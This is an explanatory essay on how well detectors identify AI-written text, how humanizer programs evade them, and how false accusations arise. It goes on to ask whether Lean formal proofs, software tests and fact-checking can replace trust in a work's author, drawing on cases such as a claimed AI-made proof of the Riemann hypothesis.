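Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. After "The library closes at", for example, "six" is a little more predictable than "dusk". Language models tend to pick likely words, so a long run of predictable ones is some evidence of AI. The detector GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies through a text, because it tends to vary more in human writing. The method is weak on routine proofs, where a human author's words are predictable too. Other detectors, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are neural networks or similar programs trained on large numbers of examples to distinguish human writing from AI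 writing.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested all three on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI passages about the same subjects. It also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages from before 2022. It also had newer AI models read five passages by an author and write a piece in the same style, then write another on the same topic from a short request.

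| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Disguised AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | Few |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | Mostly half or more |
| Jabarian and Imas | Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4% | About 5–21% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

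The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different kinds of writing. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector using the same passages they tested it on, so their results slightly overstate how well the detectors perform.

These detectors are much better than their reputation, at least on plain AI text of a few hundred words, but each does worse on some kinds of text than its average suggests. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction, which would be a serious problem for a literary prize. All three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the AI-written scientific passages that imitated an author's style. Even if a detector wrongly flags none of 495 human passages, that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

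The human passages in Epoch AI's test came from established writers, so the results are little evidence of how accurate detectors are on text by people writing in a second language. Cokyasar notes that earlier detectors wrongly flagged work by competent second-language writers at high rates. A journal would need to know whether that is still true before it used a detector on their papers.

Some people can also detect AI text. Jabarian and Imas cite Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, who found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing identify it accurately and are hard to fool. A jury could ask a few of them to read its shortlist, but Jabarian and Imas doubt that experts could screen the huge volume of text now in circulation.

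### Reworded and mixed texts

Humanizers have probably improved since Jabarian and Imas tested one. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero each missed over 96% of the AI-written text that a newer humanizer, Undetectable AI, had reworded. In November, *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five other detection methods on reworded text. Only one gave an AI passage a higher score than a human passage more than 80% of the time; guessing would do so 50% of the time. Humanizers may also change a number or alter a quotation, so a cheat who avoids detection could publish something false.

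Detection is harder still when a person and an AI system both contributed to the text, as in most AI-assisted work. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues that nobody can currently enforce rules that let referees use AI to improve the wording of a report but not to write it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged only 40% of the medical papers that openly mentioned using a language model. In the rest, the use may have been too light to count, or the detector may have missed it.

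A detector also examines only the wording, so, as Turner points out, it can't identify cases where somebody asked a model for an argument and then wrote every sentence themselves. The novelist who rewrote every line of an AI draft would probably pass, and so would a mathematician who wrote up an AI proof in her own words. The result would be correct about the sentences, but it wouldn't show where the plot or the proof came from.

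Disclosure and detection can identify mostly different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that only about one in eight economics papers whose prose resembled AI writing disclosed any AI use, and only about one in seven that disclosed AI use had such prose. Most economists who disclosed it had used AI on their data or code, which can't be detected from an introduction.

Word counts can show that AI has changed the writing in a field, but not who used it. Cokyasar tracked 31 words associated with language models, such as "delve" and "intricate", and found that they appeared 82% more often in engineering abstracts after 2022 than earlier trends predicted. Four similarly formal words that models aren't known to favour were 16% less common than predicted. This is strong evidence that engineers' writing has changed, but an individual engineer may use "delve" without using AI.

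### How many of the accused are innocent

Suppose a prize bans AI and receives 1,000 entries, 20 of which break the rule. A detector catches 18 of those. Even if it also flags only 1% of the 980 honest entries, or about ten, more than a third of the writers accused would be innocent.

The table shows how this share depends on the detector and on how many people cheat, assuming that each detector catches 90% of the cheats.

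| Honest entries flagged | Innocent share of the accused if 20 cheat | Innocent share if 300 cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 35% | 3% |
| 4% | 69% | 9% |

The same score is weaker evidence against a writer from a group that rarely uses AI than against one from a group that often does. A jury has to estimate how common cheating is before it can interpret the result, and it may have little evidence for that estimate.

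Jabarian and Imas suggest that people who use a detector first decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. They try a limit of one in 10,000, at which Pangram misses only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. The procedure is sensible, but 1,992 human passages are too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

Running a second detector helps less than it may seem to, because two detectors can make the same mistake about an unusual style. Several detectors flagged Thélyson Orélien's novel, but their results weren't independent.

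Detectors' mistakes are also harder to count in recent work. Pangram flagged 14.9% of one set of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of those authors may have used AI, so nobody can say how many of the flags were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by testing detectors on text from before ChatGPT, but that text resembles current writing less every year.

### Drafts, histories and signatures

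An accused writer can try to show how they made the work. Each kind of record supports some claims and leaves others open.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated early draft | These words or ideas existed by that date | Who made the later changes |
| Version history | When passages appeared and how they changed | Whether the writer copied them from another screen |
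| Chat log | What someone asked an AI system and what it produced | That there were no other chats |
| Signed content credential | Which program or device signed the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whose ideas the file contains |

A draft from before November 2022 is especially good evidence that a writer worked without AI, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. But the date has to come from someone other than the writer, because people can change the date on a computer file and programmers can choose the date on a commit. A copy emailed to an editor at the time is better evidence. New writers will have no drafts from before ChatGPT.

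Version histories are harder to fake. A novel that grew over 14 months, with abandoned chapters and a character whose sex changed between drafts, looks different from one that appeared in 40 large pastes. A patient cheat could retype an AI draft over several weeks and add false starts, but would lose much of the benefit of using AI. Large pastes don't prove cheating, since many people write in one program and store the result in another.

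Content credentials are records that some cameras and editing programs attach to a file. The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one pixel. An AI image generator can sign its pictures the same way and mark them as AI-generated.

A signed credential works well for showing that a news photograph came from a particular camera. It is less useful for catching people who hide their AI use, because they can remove the credential, and its absence proves little when many legitimate files never had one. Someone can also photograph an AI image on a screen and get a genuine signature from the camera. Removing the credential is even easier with text, since copying the words into a new document is enough.

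Records are generally better at proving that someone used AI than that they didn't. The tags that Boréal found in Orélien's files were evidence of some AI use, but no file could have shown that he never opened a chatbot on his phone. Honest users may also be unable to reconstruct what they did. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of an editors' panel, mentions an audience member who had consulted many models in about a hundred interactions and could no longer trace them all. Anyone who may need a record of what they did should keep it while they work.

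Records can still reduce the number of wrong accusations if a jury asks for them before it acts on a detector's result. In the prize with 20 cheats and a 1% error rate, the detector flagged 18 cheats and about ten innocent writers. Suppose that eight of the innocent writers can produce convincing records, and that two of the cheats manage to fake them. That leaves 16 cheats and two innocent writers without convincing records. Those two may write by hand and throw their drafts away.

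## Whether checking the work can replace trust in its maker

If other people can check every step of a mathematician's proof, they can be sure of the theorem without seeing her drafts or knowing whether she, a colleague or a machine found it. Programmers can test code and editors can look up facts, but those checks are less complete. A novelist who threw away her drafts, however, may be unable to show that she wrote her own novel.

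### The four-colour theorem and Kepler's conjecture

In 1976 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof that no person could check by hand. To prove that no map needs more than four colours, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain one of them. A computer then ran for about 1,200 hours and showed that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five, so the smallest such map could not contain any of them.

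The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians should be able to read through and check a whole proof, and nobody had done this for Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they had evidence that computers work, much as physicists rely on their instruments. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who at first check the proofs of a genius called Simon, but later accept results too long to check because "Simon says". He thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, except that people have good evidence of how reliable computers are. His story fits a language model better than Appel and Haken's program, which only did a calculation they had designed.

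In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem. People then had to trust only a general proof checker that others had used on many problems, instead of software written for this one. That answers most of the worry about mistakes, though nobody can yet read through all the cases.

In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of Kepler's conjecture, with about 250 pages of argument and some three gigabytes of programs and data. A panel of 12 referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but that they couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales led a project to formalize the proof, and the project finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 years of human work and 500,000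 lines.

Few authors would have had the resources for that. AI has since made formalization much faster. Hales reports that Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days this year.

### What Lean checks

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean. They write the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics.

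Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. If someone formalizes the lemma about loops but forgets to exclude a network with no points, the formal statement is false. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but states something false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

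A mistake that makes the statement false is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove it, but one that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the definition of a loop allows walking along a link and straight back, every network with a link has a loop. Lean would accept a two-line proof of that, and the file could still carry the name of the real lemma.

An expert can usually spot such a slip in a short statement. But Buzzard describes an AI-made formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in which the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof is less reassuring about definitions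 that make the theorem too easy to prove.

Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It later retracted three of the papers that had no code because of a sign error, which supports the case for formal proof. But Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, though a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might easily have assumed it did.

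More authors will soon be in this position. Gowers used an AI system to formalize a complicated paper without knowing any Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Authors who can't read Lean will need someone else to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly done rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. Careless definitions, for example, could cause such damage because later proofs would build on them.

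Lean also cannot show that a result matters. A checked proof that 7,919 is prime is as valid as a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note and published the proof itself only as Lean code. Pagel writes that the truth of the result is almost the least interesting thing about it, because hardly anyone thought the hypothesis was false. She is more struck by the new connections between branches of mathematics that must be somewhere in the code, which no human has read. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments explaining them.

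The joint statement in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the day after the announcement. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions that people should ask about AI-made Lean code. The statement answers each of them and expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had examined it |
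| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found a match |
| Could a bug have let a false proof through? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers all accepted the proof |

The first answer is especially strong here because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before anyone proved it. Nobody could therefore have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

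The fourth question is serious because Lean's developers had found a bug earlier this year that could have allowed false proofs. Several checkers written by different people are unlikely to share a mistake. Two of those used here also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the proof, but this isn't a serious problem because many others had also checked the proof.

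Independent checking can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

Alpöge's conduct shows how little this kind of checking depends on the author. He wrote in a note that a written version of the proof was over 250,000 pages long. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke, but Pagel still repeated it a week after that. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Readers may reasonably trust Alpöge's next announcement a little less, but the joke gives them no reason to doubt the theorem.

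A proof in ordinary prose doesn't give its author this protection. On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Experts then have to read the argument to decide whether the problems are real and whether the author can repair them. This may be why some mathematicians now formalize a result first and explain it later. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a "time-stamp" that lets people claim a theorem before writing it up properly.

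### What a mathematician learns from it

Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a fact, so the thousands of published results that assume it no longer need the assumption. The formal proof can also be used in other proofs. Maier reports that people combined it with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, without having to understand how the proof of the hypothesis works.

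But a mathematician can't yet learn from the code why the hypothesis is true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's note gives only fragments of the argument, and he writes that he hasn't mastered large parts of it. If a referee asked him about one of those parts, he might not be able to answer.

By contrast, experts have worked through an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alpöge expects people to simplify his proof drastically, and plans to write it up and give talks about it. Until then, the proof does little for anyone who wants mathematics to produce understanding.

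Readers also used to trust a proof partly because they understood it. Klowden and Tao point out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long argument, but that readers who see a clear strategy in it have good reason to think the error can be fixed. Readers of a formal proof don't need that reassurance, because the kernel would have rejected the wrong sign.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that something more basic is missing, which is a proof people can understand. They think a proof is special because people can in principle go through it themselves and believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, and they can't do that unless they are able to understand it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, similarly writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean but regards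 doing so as "basically an appeal to authority". Tymoczko made the same objection using the example of Simon.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that most people who accept the Riemann hypothesis now do so on somebody's word. Most people who accept a theorem from a journal do too, since few of them have read the proof and the referees may not have read all of it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on each other in practice. A formal proof seems to require less trust than an ordinary paper to establish that a theorem is true, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and only the statement and its definitions need expert reading. Somebody who wants to know why the theorem is true still needs a person, or perhaps a better AI system, to explain it.

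Lean also reduces how much collaborators need to trust one another. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. Someone who needs a lemma can take it from a stranger, or from a stranger's chatbot, and check it with Lean.

### Why passing tests is weaker

Before November, computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis in its first 12 trillion cases, but mathematicians didn't consider it proved. Programmers usually rely on far fewer tests.

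Suppose the calendar program adds 29 February every fourth year. A test of every date from 1901 to 2099, more than 72,000 of them, would find nothing wrong. The program would still fail in 2100, which isn't a leap year. A proof would have to cover every year, so whoever tried to write one would discover the mistake.

Programmers can prove things about code, as LLVM contributors do with Alive2. But a proof about a whole program needs an exact description of what the program should do, and hardly anyone has written one for a calendar. The proof would also have the same weakness as a formal theorem, since a program can match a wrong description perfectly. A coding agent adds a further difficulty when it writes both the fix and the tests. If it gets the leap-year rule wrong in the fix, the tests will probably contain the same mistake.

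Tests also don't measure whether other people can work with the code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its estimate for how strict and inconsistent they were. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, as human contributors normally can. Today's systems would probably do better, but the study still shows that code can pass the tests without being good enough to merge.

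### Whether projects accept AI code and keep it

Maintainers accept a larger share of AI-assisted code when a person stays involved. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and submitted to 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 84%, but 45% of those needed further changes first. Those revisions and the developers' choice of what to submit may explain much of the difference from METR's result.

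A much larger study, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), covers about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects accepted these less often than pull requests by humans, although the agents' changes tended to be simpler. Neither study can show how much of a gap comes from worse code and how much from maintainers' distrust of AI.

Acceptance only shows what reviewers thought at the time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) examined what happened afterwards to the work of 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with the help of AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted, or undid, didn't rise.

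This is good evidence against the prediction that a large increase in AI code must lead to a large increase in failures, but it has limits. If a team reverts two of every 100 changes and goes from making 100 changes to making 200, it reverts four instead of two, so users may see twice as many failures even though the rate is the same. Programmers also often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. And the developers were employees with colleagues and managers, so the result may not apply to strangers who send code to an open-source project.

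There is less evidence on whether AI-assisted code is harder to maintain, and it is mixed. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg and colleagues report an experiment with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then extended that code without AI. The second group worked about as fast on the AI-assisted code as on the rest, and the code they wrote was about as good in both cases. But *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, found that the gain in speed soon faded, while the code stayed more complex and drew more automatic warnings about possible faults.

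The experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect, but it involved one small task, and problems with a program's overall design may take years to appear. For now, a maintainer has to judge a large AI-written change partly by whether its contributor understands the code and will come back to repair it.

### Facts, experience and sincerity

An editor can check some of an essay's claims without relying on its author. If the essay against closing the library says that the nearest alternative is two bus rides away, she can look at a map and a timetable. If it quotes a councillor, she can find the minutes of the meeting. She should do this whoever wrote the essay, but it is particularly useful with AI-assisted text because a language model can invent a convincing quotation.

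An essay can mislead even when every sentence in it has been checked. An essay about a town library might truthfully say that visits rose by 40% last year but leave out that the library was closed for repairs for half of the previous year. An editor who knows the town might notice the omission, but she can't look up everything a writer decided not to mention.

Originality is also easier to disprove than to prove. La Presse found the article a newspaper column came from, which showed that Thélyson Orélien had copied the column. When a search finds no source, the passage may be original, or its source may be in another language or an unscanned book. AI-generated text may have no single source to find, even if the idea came from somebody else.

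Lived experience sometimes leaves records. James Frey's memoir *A Million Little Pieces* described nearly three months in jail, but in 2006 the website The Smoking Gun used police records to show that he had spent only a few hours in custody. But most of what readers value in a memoir leaves no record. School records might show that a woman grew up near the library, but they wouldn't show what it felt like to read her first book there.

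Sincerity is harder still to check. A widow can confirm that a letter of condolence gets her husband's name and job right, but the sender could have given those details to a chatbot and had it write the letter. She judges whether the sender meant it by what she knows about him and how he behaves afterwards.

### Who is left to trust

The table applies these limits to the essay, the lemma and the calendar fix.

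| Work | What a stranger can check | What still rests on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma about loops | Every step of the proof | Whether the definitions are the intended ones, and whether the lemma is worth having |
| Calendar fix | Whether it works on the dates tested | Whether it works on other dates, fits the rest of the program and will get repairs |
| Essay against closing the library | Bus routes, opening hours and quotations | Whether the writer learned to read there, means what she says and left out nothing important |

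The person in the last column can be someone other than the author. In mathematics, it can be the people who wrote and examined the definitions, and those who built the checkers. None of them needed to know Alpöge or have any opinion of him. A good maintainer can likewise judge for herself whether the calendar fix suits the rest of the program, but any later repairs depend on the contributor or on her own free time.

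An editor can check the essay's bus routes equally well whether a person or a chatbot looked them up. But if the writer says she learned to read at the library, the editor will usually have to take her word for it, even if she wrote every sentence without AI.
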